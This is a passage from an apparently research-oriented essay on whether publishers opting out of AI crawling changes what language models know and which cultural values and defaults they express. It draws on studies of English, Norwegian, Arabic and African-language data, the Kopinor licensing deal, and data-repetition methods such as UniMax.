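Fan and colleagues also used Pinocchio, a test that sorts factual questions into categories. The model trained on all the text did noticeably better in two categories: facts stored in tables, lists or databases, and false claims worded to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that medical and scientific sites, many of which opt out, contain a lot of structured text, and that newspaper articles help a model resist falsehoods.

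The first explanation is plausible, although the questions about structured facts come from Wikipedia articles. If it is right, the model probably lost practice at reading tables more than it lost the facts. The second explanation is harder to accept without more evidence, because the experiment removed all kinds of opted-out text at once.

The clearest loss was in medicine. Using the method that takes less compute, Fan and colleagues started from a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained different versions of it on another 100 billion. The versions differed in which opted-out sites they included, in proportion to their share of the original corpus. PubMedQA contains questions about biomedical research, and the last column covers claims about public health and science.

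| Text in the final stage | PubMedQA | Health and science claims |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted text only | 61.4% | 44.5% |
| Permitted text and news | 61.2% | 44.7% |
| Permitted text, maths and science | 61.6% | 45.6% |
| Permitted text and medicine | 63.0% | 46.9% |

The news and maths rows roughly show how much scores vary by chance. Medical text added 1.6 points on the first test and 2.4 on the second, more than either news or maths. The medical sites included WebMD, Healthline and the publisher BioMed Central.

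In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, adding medical text changed the two scores by −0.4 and +0.6 points, which is no clear gap. A model may need to be fairly well trained before it can use specialist text. Commercial models are much larger and train for longer, so they could have more medical knowledge to lose. But Fan and colleagues found that the gaps on Pinocchio as a whole were less prominent after longer training, so the effect doesn't simply grow with scale.

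The comparison between subjects is somewhat uneven because the opted-out medical sites held about 10 billion tokens, against 1 billion for the news sites and 1.4 billion for maths and science. Medicine may have stood out partly because it had more text. The three groups together account for only about 3% of the roughly 400 billion tokens that the opt-outs removed, since most of the removed text came from smaller sites that this part of the experiment left out.

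Training on opted-out news made no clear difference to scores on questions about Reuters articles published after October 2021. With the longer training, the scores were 65.1% without the news sites and 64.6% with them.

For a narrower test of news knowledge, Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on *New York Times* articles. Of the two models trained from scratch, the one trained on all the text answered 28.9% correctly and the one trained without opted-out text answered 27.5%. The difference is 14 questions, and guessing would give 25%, but Fan and colleagues treat it as a loss of specific knowledge. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, answered 89.8% of the same questions correctly. Because the two smaller models scored close to chance, their results are a poor guide to how much GPT-4o would lose if it were trained without the newspaper's articles.

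### Copies on other sites

Fan and colleagues attribute the small gaps to copies of refused articles that remain on other sites. They found that documents sharing a run of 50 words with a page on the *New York Times* site made up 0.354% of the full corpus and 0.267% of the filtered one, so about three quarters of the original share remained after filtering.

Some publishers that opt out also republish other people's work. Medical Xpress, a health news site, had carried a Stanford University press release about a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome. An Australian health site that allows crawlers had the same text, so filtering out Medical Xpress removed one copy of the announcement and left another.

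Other outlets may also report the same facts in their own words. Fan and colleagues suspect that text from many small publishers makes up for the missing text from large ones. That would explain why the model trained without the 1,158 news publishers did no worse on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time.

This explanation depends on having many outlets. Suppose each outlet that covers an event has an even chance of opting out, whatever the others do. If 20 outlets cover it, the chance that all of them opt out is less than one in a million. If two cover it, the chance is one in four, and if only one does, it is one in two. Many outlets cover an election in the United States, but a decision by a district council in northern Nigeria may be reported by only one Hausa newspaper. The risk is higher when outlets share a web host that opts them all out by default.

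A model trained on many languages can sometimes learn from English text the facts missing from its Hausa text. That should work for a war or a World Cup, which English-language media cover in detail, but an English article doesn't teach the model how a Hausa journalist would phrase the story.

The English corpus was also so large, even after filtering, that each model trained from scratch saw only about 2% of it. A developer with that much text can lose 8% of it without having to train on any page twice.

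### The Mímir experiment

Norway tested what happens when publishers' text makes up a much larger part of the available data. In 2023 the government asked the National Library to find out whether copyrighted material improved Norwegian language models and to propose ways of paying its creators, according to *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026) by Kopinor, which licenses the copying of published works for Norwegian authors and publishers. The library set up a research project called Mímir with several other institutions.

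In 2024 researchers compared a base corpus of 40 billion words with an extended corpus of 82 billion words that included publishers' books and newspapers. They trained 17 models of seven billion parameters each and scored them on 28 tasks. Some models learned from one of the two corpora, while others received further training on a particular kind of text or on instructions. Adding both books and newspapers tended to improve performance, but adding fiction seemed to reduce it.

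The comparison between the two main corpora can't separate the effect of the added text's quality from the effect of its quantity. The extended corpus had about twice as many words, and a language model generally improves with more text, even of ordinary quality. To isolate quality, the researchers would have needed a third corpus with 42 billion extra words of Norwegian web text, if they could find that much. The distinction matters less to a developer who has already used all the available web text, because publishers' text is then the main way to get more words.

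Adding novels gave the models more text but seemed to make them worse, which is some evidence that the amount of text isn't all that matters. Novels may be less useful than newspapers for the skills the tasks measured, such as answering questions. They could easily help more on a test of dialogue or storytelling.

The results of Mímir and the study by Fan and colleagues are compatible because the two removed very different amounts of text. English opt-outs removed 8% of a corpus of trillions of tokens, while leaving out Norwegian publishers removed about half of an already small one. Much of the Norwegian text probably also had fewer copies elsewhere, since people rarely republish whole books on blogs.

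### What Norway paid for

The National Library and Kopinor signed a contract in December 2025, published in English as Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026). The contract cites Mímir as evidence of the value of protected text. The state pays 45 million kroner for 2026, with later payments adjusted for inflation. The library may train on newspaper text more than a year old, but the contract excludes magazines, specialist press and pictures.

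With a single contract, the library avoids the cost of negotiating with each newspaper, a cost that kept small archives out of the commercial deals. The library may also use papers that Kopinor doesn't represent if the authorities approve Kopinor for that purpose. The library can release the resulting models publicly, but it can't share the training corpus without further agreements with the rightsholders. Norwegian universities may train research models on the text if the library has the legal authority to share it with them.

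Newspapers can withdraw from future training, as with an opt-out on the open web, but the library agreed to this on condition that the remaining text stays representative in volume, language, genre and period. If withdrawals leave, say, only large papers from Oslo, the library can renegotiate the price or end the contract. The library is therefore paying for some protection against an unrepresentative corpus as well as for permission to copy.

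In November 2026 the newspapers' trade association, Mediebedriftene, announced in *Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!* that the first payment was ready for distribution. For books, Kopinor and the library have finished negotiating an agreement, but the government's proposed budget for 2027 includes no money for it. Kopinor and its co-signatories, who represent publishers and non-fiction writers, argue that books add long passages of connected reasoning and specialist knowledge that newspapers lack. They cite the Mímir experiment in support but don't mention its result for fiction. On test scores alone, the experiment gives the government a better reason to pay for non-fiction than for novels, though compensating novelists may be worthwhile for other reasons.

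### The first licensed models

In May 2026, the National Library of Norway (2026) released Borealis, the first models made under the agreement, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It released versions with and without licensed text. The versions with licensed text differed only in being trained on about 10,000 extra tasks, each to write a headline or introduction for a newspaper article. They scored slightly higher on some measures.

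This is close to a direct measurement of what licensed text adds, but very little text was used, and only after the main training. The library expects larger differences once it trains on the newspapers themselves. It had already predicted in its annual report, Nasjonalbiblioteket's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026), that such models would perform "langt betre" (far better).

It has since begun that training. Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026), from the company that runs Norway's national supercomputers, reports that the models launched in August used newspapers in both the main training and later tuning. The library's AI laboratory lists the sources for one of these models, with word counts by language, in NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*. The list shows which languages gained text, but it comes without test scores that could show whether the newspapers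 made the model better.

Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, and most people use Bokmål. The Sámi languages belong to a different family and have far fewer speakers. The table shows how many words were available before the developers repeated scarce text to give it more weight.

| Language | Words in the corpus | From licensed newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Bokmål | 24.3 billion | 13% |
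| Nynorsk | 1.1 billion | 29% |
| Northern Sámi | 42 million | 0.06% |
| South Sámi | 2.5 million | 2.2% |
| Lule Sámi | 1.9 million | 0.1% |

Licensed newspapers matter about twice as much for Nynorsk as for Bokmål, because Nynorsk has much less text on the web. The newspapers supply 318 million words of Nynorsk, compared with 374 million from FineWeb2. For a language with so little web text, one national agreement can supply nearly as much text as a large web corpus.

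The Sámi languages gained almost nothing from the newspaper agreement, although one of its aims is to support models in Sámi. The newspapers supplied only about 24,000 words of Northern Sámi, while scanned library books supplied 2.2 million, more than 90 times as many. If protected books follow the same pattern, the unfunded book agreement could do more for Northern Sámi than the newspaper agreement has. The figures may change if more Sámi newspapers join, and they may be inaccurate because software that labels languages can miscount small languages.

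Even the licensed Borealis models were trained partly on text that nobody in Norway licensed. The library built them from Gemma, a family of models that Google had already trained, and Kopinor's contract explicitly excludes that earlier training. Comparing Borealis versions can therefore show what Norwegian newspapers add to an existing model, but not how a model would perform if trained only on permitted text.

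### Models trained only on permitted text

Developers have trained such models using two different definitions of permission. Apertus's developers kept text from sites that had not opted out, treating silence as permission. EleutherAI and its collaborators instead treated silence as refusal when they trained Comma, a pair of English-focused models released in 2025. They used the Common Pile, a collection of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. The two approaches roughly correspond to the two ways the law can treat a website with no opt-out.

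The stricter definition reduces performance more, at least by current standards. The Comma models have seven billion parameters and were trained on one and two trillion tokens. They performed about as well as the first two generations of Meta's Llama models of the same size, which were trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. But those Llama models date from 2023, and newer models of similar size, trained on many times more text, do considerably better. Comma was relatively strong on academic knowledge and weaker on some tests of everyday common sense. Openly licensed sources include plenty of research papers and government documents, but few of the personal websites where people describe everyday life.

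Apertus was trained on much more text and covers far more languages. According to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, its eight-billion-parameter version roughly matched a Llama 3.1 model of the same size on general tests. It did better on XCOPA, which tests whether a model can identify the likely cause or effect of everyday events in 11 languages, including Swahili. The larger Apertus model also translated between German and Romansh, a small Swiss language, better than a Llama model of the same size.

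These results show that a developer can respect opt-outs and still produce a capable multilingual model. They don't measure the compliance gap, because Apertus and Llama differ in much more than whether their developers respected opt-outs. The Apertus developers gave languages other than English a larger share of the training data and made a particular effort to include Romansh, which may have helped Romansh much more than any opt-out hurt it. To measure the effect of the opt-outs, the developers would have to train a second Apertus on the unfiltered corpus and compare the two models in each language.

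The choice between the two definitions would matter more for a small language than for English. If silence counts as permission, the Hausa newspaper in Kano stays in the corpus. If only an open licence counts, it drops out, along with every other Hausa site whose publisher has never considered the question. Wikipedia and out-of-copyright translations of scripture would remain. English would lose more words under the stricter rule but would still have enough books, papers and public records to train a reasonable model.

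### A test in an African language

No one appears to have published a comparison of this kind for an African language. Masakhane's loss of JW300 is the closest to a natural experiment, but there are no matched scores for translation systems trained with and without it.

The exact method of Fan and colleagues would be difficult to copy in Swahili, because FineWeb2 has only about 1.05 billion Swahili tokens. Training a model on 100 billion tokens of Swahili alone would mean repeating the corpus about 95 times. It would be more practical to continue training an existing multilingual model on two versions of the Swahili data, as in their second method. The starting model's training data would need to exclude the text under study, or the model might already have learned the answers.

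Few African-language sites currently opt out, so removing only those sites might change almost nothing. A more useful experiment would remove a language's largest news publisher, to show what speakers would lose if it opted out. For a comparison that Mímir lacks, another version of the training data could drop the same number of words at random. If the model trained without the publisher did worse than the model trained with random losses, the kind of text removed would be responsible, not just the amount.

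The tests would have to cover things that mainly local media report, such as a regional court case or the price of maize in a particular market. Questions translated from an English exam would miss most of the loss, because the model could have learned the answers in English. Researchers should also have speakers of the language judge the model's writing, since it could be factually correct and still sound like a translation.

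## What missing text does to viewpoints and cultural defaults

A model can keep its score on a knowledge test and still lose a perspective. The word covers three things here: the facts a model knows about a society, the values it expresses, and what it assumes when the user has named no culture. For Kenya, one could test them like this:

| Sense | Question to the model | What to check |
|---|---|---|
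| Facts | Which agency publishes Kenya's census results? | Whether it names the Kenya National Bureau of Statistics |
| Values | How important is religion in life? | How close its answer is to the answers Kenyans give |
| Default | When does the school year start? (from a parent in Nairobi who doesn't mention Kenya) | Whether it assumes September, as in the United States, or allows for January |

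*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) uses the question of when the school year starts to show how a model's defaults can differ from the facts it has learned. A model will answer September, which is wrong for Australia, India and Japan. The right dates for all three countries were probably in its training data, but it uses one country's date as the default. The same can happen with values. A model may correctly predict that most Kenyans call religion very important, yet give a different answer when the question doesn't mention Kenya.

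Missing text should affect facts, values and defaults differently. A model can still learn a fact if one site that allows crawlers reports it, but its defaults depend on which answer is most common in the corpus. The small data compliance gap on general knowledge tests is therefore weak evidence about how missing text affects values and defaults.

### Comparing a model with a population

Researchers usually measure a model's values by giving it questions from an opinion survey and comparing its answers with people's. Most use the World Values Survey, which interviews samples of the general population in dozens of countries, including Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco. Its latest wave began in 2017 and has 259 questions, according to *Aligned but Flattened* (2026). The method dates from 2023, when Durmus and colleagues built the GlobalOpinionQA test from this survey and Pew Research Center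 surveys. That year, Tao and colleagues also compared GPT models' answers with national survey results in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023).

For a question whose answers have a natural order, a common measure is the normalised Wasserstein distance. When the model gives a single answer, the formula is simple:

```
distance = average number of steps between the model's answer
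           and each respondent's answer ÷ (number of options − 1)
```

Suppose 70% of a country's respondents call religion very important, 20% rather important, 6% not very important and 4% not at all important. If the model answers "rather important", it is one step from 76% of respondents and two steps from 4%, an average of 0.84 steps. Dividing by three gives a distance of 0.28. Answering "very important" would give 0.15, the lowest possible distance for this country. If respondents were spread evenly over the four options, the lowest possible distance would be 0.33. A large distance may therefore mean that respondents disagree with one another, so changes in distance are more informative than the distance itself.

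In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 101 survey questions and 13 country-language combinations, using this measure and a similar one for unordered answers. They started from each model's answer in English with no country named, then changed the prompt in four ways and checked whether the answer moved closer to the survey. Positive numbers in the table mean that it did.

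| Model | Starting distance | Question in the local language | Told the user's country | Asked to play a local person | Asked to predict a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | −0.005 | +0.007 | +0.031 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | −0.010 | +0.018 | +0.019 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | +0.012 | +0.038 | +0.059 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.31 | −0.034 | −0.007 | +0.020 | +0.034 |

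Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction reduced the distance by about a fifth. The model evidently contained information about other countries' values that did not affect its answers when the prompt named no country. The improvements were largest on religion, gender roles and work. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

Kenya and Egypt were among the countries where asking the models for a prediction helped most, partly because survey answers there were far from the models' starting answers. However, the Kenyan comparison uses only respondents who took the interview in English, and they may differ from Kenyans who chose Swahili.

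### Results from African countries and languages

Models match the values of some African countries much less closely than those of their neighbours. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models, including GPT-5, against surveys from 16 countries in North Africa and the Middle East. A model scores 1 when its answer equals the national average and 0 when the two are at opposite ends of the scale. On 29 sensitive questions, about subjects such as gender equality and religious tolerance, scores ranged from 0.53 for Algeria to 0.73 for Palestine. Because the score uses averages, a model can do well by choosing a middle answer for a country where people are sharply divided.

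Zahraei and colleagues also found that models often fail to distinguish between Arabic-speaking countries. For 66.5% of questions in Arabic, a model gave the same answer for all 14 countries, compared with 46.5% in English. The answers for Sudan and Iraq were nearly identical, although survey respondents in the 14 countries differ considerably. Adding more Arabic text to a corpus might not improve a model's answers for Sudan much if nothing in the text distinguishes Sudan from the other 13 countries.

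For African languages, researchers have mostly tested customs and cultural knowledge. *AfriNORM* (Gali, Belay and colleagues, 2026) includes 65 questions about what Yoruba custom requires or forbids. In one, a young man called Ade is seated when an elder enters and doesn't greet him. The correct answer is that Ade must greet the elder at once, because a junior always greets first. One wrong option is the culturally neutral answer that greetings go both ways and the person entering usually speaks first. The other is an invented custom that Ade may not speak until the elder acknowledges him.

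| Model | Correct in English | Correct in Yoruba | Chose the invented custom in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 89% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% | 89% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 52% | 38% |

GPT-5 got nearly all the customs right in English. It got six fewer right in Yoruba, and newer models may have closed that gap. None of the three models chose the neutral answer much more often in Yoruba than in English, so the drop seems to come more from difficulty with the language than from falling back on Western manners. However, the test can't measure cultural defaults, because the prompt identifies the scenario as Yoruba. Measuring them would require asking what Ade should do without naming the culture.

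*Afri-MCQA* (2026) is broader, with 7,500 question-and-answer pairs about culture, written by native speakers in 15 languages from 12 African countries. When speakers used these languages to ask open-ended questions about pictures, models with downloadable weights got almost none right. Separate tests of language skill also showed large gaps between English and the African languages. Azime and colleagues report the same pattern in 14 African languages on tasks that have little to do with culture, such as mathematics and reading comprehension. A low score on a cultural test in Hausa or Wolof may therefore mean only that the model misunderstood the question.

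### Experiments that change the training text

Surveys of finished models can't show which text produced an answer, so researchers have to change the training text to find out. In 2023, Feng and colleagues took existing models, very small by current standards, and trained them further on politically slanted news and social media posts. The models' answers to a political questionnaire shifted toward the slant of the text. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), the slant also affected how the models detected hate speech and misinformation.

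The most thorough recent work concerns government-controlled news. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) first searched for such news in CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking official sites would leave most of the copied text in the corpus.

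The researchers then trained Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its original training data, on additional Chinese documents. One version received state-scripted news, another received other state-controlled news about the same subjects and dates, and a third received random Chinese web pages. All versions then received the same standard English tuning. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons on questions in Chinese about China's politics. The other two sets also produced more favourable answers, but less often. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it is a democracy.

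This is good evidence that a modest amount of text can change the opinions a model expresses. The 80% figure, though, measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. The model also trained on the new articles last, when they may have more influence than the same text mixed into a corpus of trillions of tokens. And the experiment added text, whereas an opt-out removes it.

Removal can still have a similar effect if one side removes more of its text. Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned outlets often stay free to read while independent publishers restrict access, much as unreliable and partisan outlets refuse AI crawlers less often than others do. If state media supply a quarter of the political text in a language and half of the other text drops out, the state's share rises to 40% without any new articles.

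Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond China by comparing models' answers about each of 37 countries in English and in a language spoken mainly in that country. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to favour the government more. Messing (2026), one of the researchers, repeated the test on newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers. South Africa was the only African country in the original 37. The test leaves out languages such as Swahili, whose speakers are spread over several countries.

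Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that has little other text and is used mainly in one country. Their examples of powerful institutions include religious denominations. Bible translations and the Jehovah's Witnesses' magazines fit this description well in many small African languages, so a model's answers about medicine or marriage in those languages might lean towards one church's teaching. An experiment like the one on Llama 2 could test this cheaply.

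### Leaving out a continent or a century

Mukherjee and colleagues simulated an opt-out more closely by removing text before training. They trained billion-parameter models on English-language news from Africa, America, Asia and Europe, and others on the same number of tokens but without news from one of the continents. Leaving out any continent made the model worse at predicting news from that continent, and adding labels for the country and source did not compensate.

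Leaving out the American news, which came from the United States, Canada and Jamaica, did the least damage, apparently because news from the other continents overlapped with it. African news shared few names of people and places with news from elsewhere. If the same holds on the wider web, American publishers' refusals may matter less than their number suggests, while a few refusals in Nigeria or Kenya could remove text with no close substitute. But the researchers did not compare the values of the models trained without a continent's news, and losing a whole continent's news is a far larger loss than any recorded wave of opt-outs.

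Models trained only on old books and newspapers are an extreme case of removal, because they lack all modern text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two small models trained on Polish published before 1918. When the researchers entered a phrase that newspapers of the time used for debates about Jews in Galicia, the smaller model continued with an antisemitic stereotype of the period. When they entered a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model produced a birth notice. These are single samples, but they show that the smaller model could reproduce the prejudice when given a phrase associated with it.

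Larger models of this kind now exist. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents one with seven billion parameters. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) put 12 moral questions to talkie-1930, which learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that telling a modern model to write like someone from the past is an unconvincing substitute, so an instruction evidently can't cancel everything a model has learned from its corpus.

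Much old text is free to use because its copyright has expired. A developer who uses copyrighted text only with the owner's permission has to rely more on old text, so the resulting model learns more of the values of earlier periods, as Levendowski warned in 2018.

### Whether later tuning matters more

The claim about opt-outs depends on the training corpus shaping what a model says. One objection is that developers shape the model's values afterwards, when they tune it to follow instructions. They usually train it first to imitate example answers, and then on preferences, which are judgements by paid raters or other models about which of two answers is better. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asserts that such judgements inevitably reflect the raters' cultural backgrounds.

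*Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through tuning to see when their values appear. The example answers used in tuning generally established a model's values, and training on preferences rarely changed them much. In these experiments, then, the people or models who wrote the examples had more influence than the raters. A direct test of the raters' influence would require tuning the same model twice, for instance once with judgements from Kenyans and once with judgements from Americans.

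Later tuning can also hide values that the model has already learned. Zahraei and colleagues followed OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, through three stages of tuning. Its refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% and then 36%. When it did answer, its match with the surveys improved after the first stage, from 0.60 to 0.67, then stayed level. Across all the models, when a model refused, the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers matched the surveys slightly better than freely given answers did (0.72 against 0.69). The two figures come from different questions, so part of the gap may reflect which questions models refuse.

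Zahraei and colleagues classed 11 of the 29 sensitive questions as cases where tuning suppressed a fairly accurate answer. On nine others, mostly about gender equality, models answered readily, but their answers were far from the survey results. The researchers expect that only training text from the region would correct those answers. If they are right, the training text limits what tuning can reveal, even where tuning decides what users see.

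Pretraining and later tuning both played a role in other experiments too. The shift that Waight and colleagues produced with state news survived standard tuning in English. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024), from Norway's Mímir project, found that tuning on nearly 5,000 Norwegian instructions narrowed the gap between models trained with and without publishers' text. That gap was in skills, but a gap in values could narrow the same way. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), researchers searched OLMo 2's training data for phrases from its answers to moral questions. A larger share of the matches came from later-stage data for other languages than for English. The researchers caution that this text may only resemble the style of a moral explanation and not be where the model learned its morals.

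The objection therefore weakens the case for a large effect from opt-outs but doesn't rule one out. Tuning every model on the same examples will probably erase some of the differences that come from their training corpora. Differences are most likely to survive on subjects the examples don't cover, and examples written mainly in English will leave out much of Kenyan or Nigerian life.

### Whether the language of the question matters

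Asking a model questions in Arabic often doesn't bring its answers closer to those of Arabic speakers, as it should if the model's values in Arabic came mainly from Arabic text. Wedgwood and colleagues found that changing only the language made three of their four models slightly worse. Zahraei and colleagues found that switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered the match by 0.05 on average, and that it fell even for most of the models built for Arabic. They can't tell whether the models misjudged the culture or just handled the language less well.

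Two other studies did find an effect. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), which also uses the World Values Survey, concludes that language can significantly steer models towards a country's opinions. Waight and colleagues had nine people compare answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing the original language. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer to the same question in English in 75% of cases. For questions about other subjects, the figure was close to 50%.

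These findings are compatible if language matters most on subjects where one side dominates the text. Chinese articles about the Communist Party repeat official phrases, so the model learns a distinctive set of answers. By contrast, no institution writes most of the Arabic text about whether work is important in life. *Clash of Languages* (2026) supports this reading. It found that prompt language shifted models' political neutrality, but a gap between two languages on one topic could narrow or reverse on another.

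A model's answers in Hausa may therefore reflect values it learned largely from English text. If so, the model's knowledge and fluency would suffer more than its values would change if Hausa publishers withheld their text, and changes to the English corpus could affect the answers Hausa speakers receive.

### A default older than the opt-outs

Opt-outs can't have created the Western default, because it predates them. Tao and colleagues compared five GPT models with national surveys and found that all five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Developers had collected most of the models' training text before publishers began to block AI crawlers in 2023. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports that naming a country in the prompt improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries in the later models but did not remove the default.

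The imbalance in the training text is a more likely cause. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) compared what OLMo-7B wrote about the food and clothing of 110 cultures with the text it was trained on. The model named more memorised, culture-specific items for cultures that appeared often in the corpus, and none for some rare cultures. It also tended to name extremely common items regardless of the culture. These are correlations within one model, but they are what we would expect if defaults follow frequency.

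Opt-outs could still strengthen or weaken the default. Judging by language alone, they should weaken it a little, since Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that English lost a larger share of its tokens than other languages did. But a small shift in proportions rarely changes which answer is most common. Suppose 80 pages in a corpus give September as the start of the school year and 10 give January. If 8% of the September pages are removed, January's share rises from 11% to 12%, and September is still the most likely answer. More than 70 of the 80 September pages would have to be removed before January became more common.

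In a small language, one publisher's opt-out could be enough to change a default. Suppose a corpus has six pages with the local date, four of them from one newspaper, and five machine-translated pages with the American date. If the newspaper opts out, only two pages with the local date remain, and the American date becomes the most common. Models don't count pages this simply, and they may carry over defaults from English anyway. Still, the example suggests that researchers are more likely to find an effect of opt-outs on defaults in languages with few publishers than in English.

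### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained models with and without opted-out text and then compared their values or cultural defaults. Fan and colleagues trained such models but tested them on knowledge and reasoning. The Mímir researchers tested for social bias but did not check whether publishers' text brought the models' values closer to those of Norwegians.

A direct test would extend the idea of the data compliance gap to values, country by country:

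```
cultural gap = distance from the country's answers without opted-out text
               − distance with all the text
```

A positive gap would mean that removing the text moved the model away from that country. The experiment would need three corpora: one with all the text, one without text from sites that have opted out, and one with as many tokens removed from each language as in the second, but chosen at random. The third would help separate the effect of which text is removed from the effect of how much is removed. Several models should be trained on each corpus, since two training runs can differ by chance.

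Researchers would also have to test the models before and after tuning. To separate the effects of the corpus and the tuning, they could tune one copy of each model on example answers written by Kenyans and another on answers written by Americans. If the cultural gap disappeared with both sets of answers, the tuning would have overridden the corpus.

The questions should cover all three senses of perspective. Local facts would have to come from local sources, and each survey question would need one version that names a country and one that doesn't. For defaults, speakers of English, Swahili and Hausa could write everyday questions in those languages that mention no place, such as when school starts or what to serve at a wedding. They should check whether the model understood each question, so that poor language skill isn't mistaken for a foreign perspective.

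A hundred survey questions would probably be too few to detect the effect of opt-outs. If the difference in distance between two models varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average gap below about 0.04 on 101 questions could easily be chance. Changing the language of the prompt moved Wedgwood and colleagues' averages by no more than 0.034, and opt-outs might well have a smaller effect. With 1,000 questions, researchers could detect a gap of about 0.013.

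The models would also have to be large enough to answer a survey sensibly. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models of one and three billion parameters without location labels, the models' answers were unlike those of any real country. De la Rosa and colleagues used about 50,000 hours of processor time for each seven-billion-parameter model they trained from scratch. At that rate, training three models on each of three corpora would take about 450,000 hours.

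A version of this experiment that needs less compute would train an existing open model further on Swahili or Hausa text, once with and once without the sites that opt out. The result would probably overstate how much the same opt-outs would affect a model trained from scratch, because the new text would come last in training. If even this version showed no cultural gap, today's opt-outs would be unlikely to have a large effect in that language.

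## Whether developers can make up for missing text

A developer that loses text to opt-outs can change the mix that remains by repeating text it still has, translating text from another language, or having a language model write more. If these substitutes work well, the makeup of a corpus depends more on the developer's choices than on which publishers refused, and the claim that opt-outs change whose perspectives models learn becomes much weaker.

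### Repeating a small language

Suppose a developer has 1,000 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Swahili, which is about as much Swahili as FineWeb2 holds. In natural proportions, Swahili would make up 0.1% of the training text. Temperature sampling increases that share by raising each language's token count to a power below one:

```
language's share = (its tokens)^power
                   ÷ sum of (tokens)^power over all languages
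```

With a power of 0.3, English's advantage over Swahili shrinks from 1,000:1 to about 8:1, so Swahili's share rises to about 11%. In a run of 1,000 billion tokens, about 112 billion would be Swahili. Only 1 billion exist, so the model would train on the same text about 112 times.

Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) report in *UniMax* that two widely used multilingual models, XLM-R and mT5, used this power. A model that makes so many passes over the same text can overfit, meaning it memorises that text and gets worse at predicting new text in the same language. In their experiments, overfitting on Yoruba was clear in the largest of three models but not obvious in the smallest.

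UniMax, the method they proposed, limits the number of passes over each language's text. The developer goes through the languages from smallest to largest, each time dividing the remaining training budget equally among the languages that are left. If a language's share would take more passes than the limit, it gets only the maximum number of passes, and the rest of its share goes to the larger languages. With a limit of four, Swahili gets 4 billion tokens in the example and English gets 996 billion.

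An opt-out therefore has a different effect under each method. The table shows what happens if refusals remove 40% of the Swahili text.

| Method | Distinct Swahili tokens | Swahili's share of training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 0.3 | 1 billion | 11.2% | 112 |
| Power of 0.3, after refusals | 0.6 billion | 9.7% | 162 |
| Limit of four passes | 1 billion | 0.4% | 4 |
| Limit of four passes, after refusals | 0.6 billion | 0.24% | 4 |

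When 40% of the Swahili text is withdrawn, temperature sampling keeps most of Swahili's share of the training data by repeating the remaining documents more often. Anyone who checks only the published language shares could therefore miss a large withdrawal. Under UniMax, Swahili's share falls by 40% too.

### How many passes help

The usual rule of thumb for repeating text comes from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who trained models on a single repeated corpus. Up to four passes over the text were nearly as useful as new text, and further passes stopped helping at around 40. More recent work suggests that developers can usefully repeat text in a small language more times if they mix it with plenty of fresh English. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 small models on such mixtures. The best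 number of passes over the small language's text rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. Results for Swahili were similar to those for German and French.

Twenty passes would give Swahili 2% of the training in the example, far less than the 11% from temperature sampling. The limit may also be lower for commercial models. The largest model that Sedova and colleagues trained had 805 million parameters, and larger models overfit sooner, though their best predictions were still better than those of smaller models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found more overfitting in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network to process each token and are common among large models. But *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that strong weight decay, a training setting that keeps a model's parameters small, reduced overfitting by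 about 70%.

Sedova and colleagues estimate the value of repeated text with a formula adapted from Muennighoff's study:

```
useful tokens = distinct tokens
                × [1 + R × (1 − e^(−(passes − 1) ÷ R))]
```

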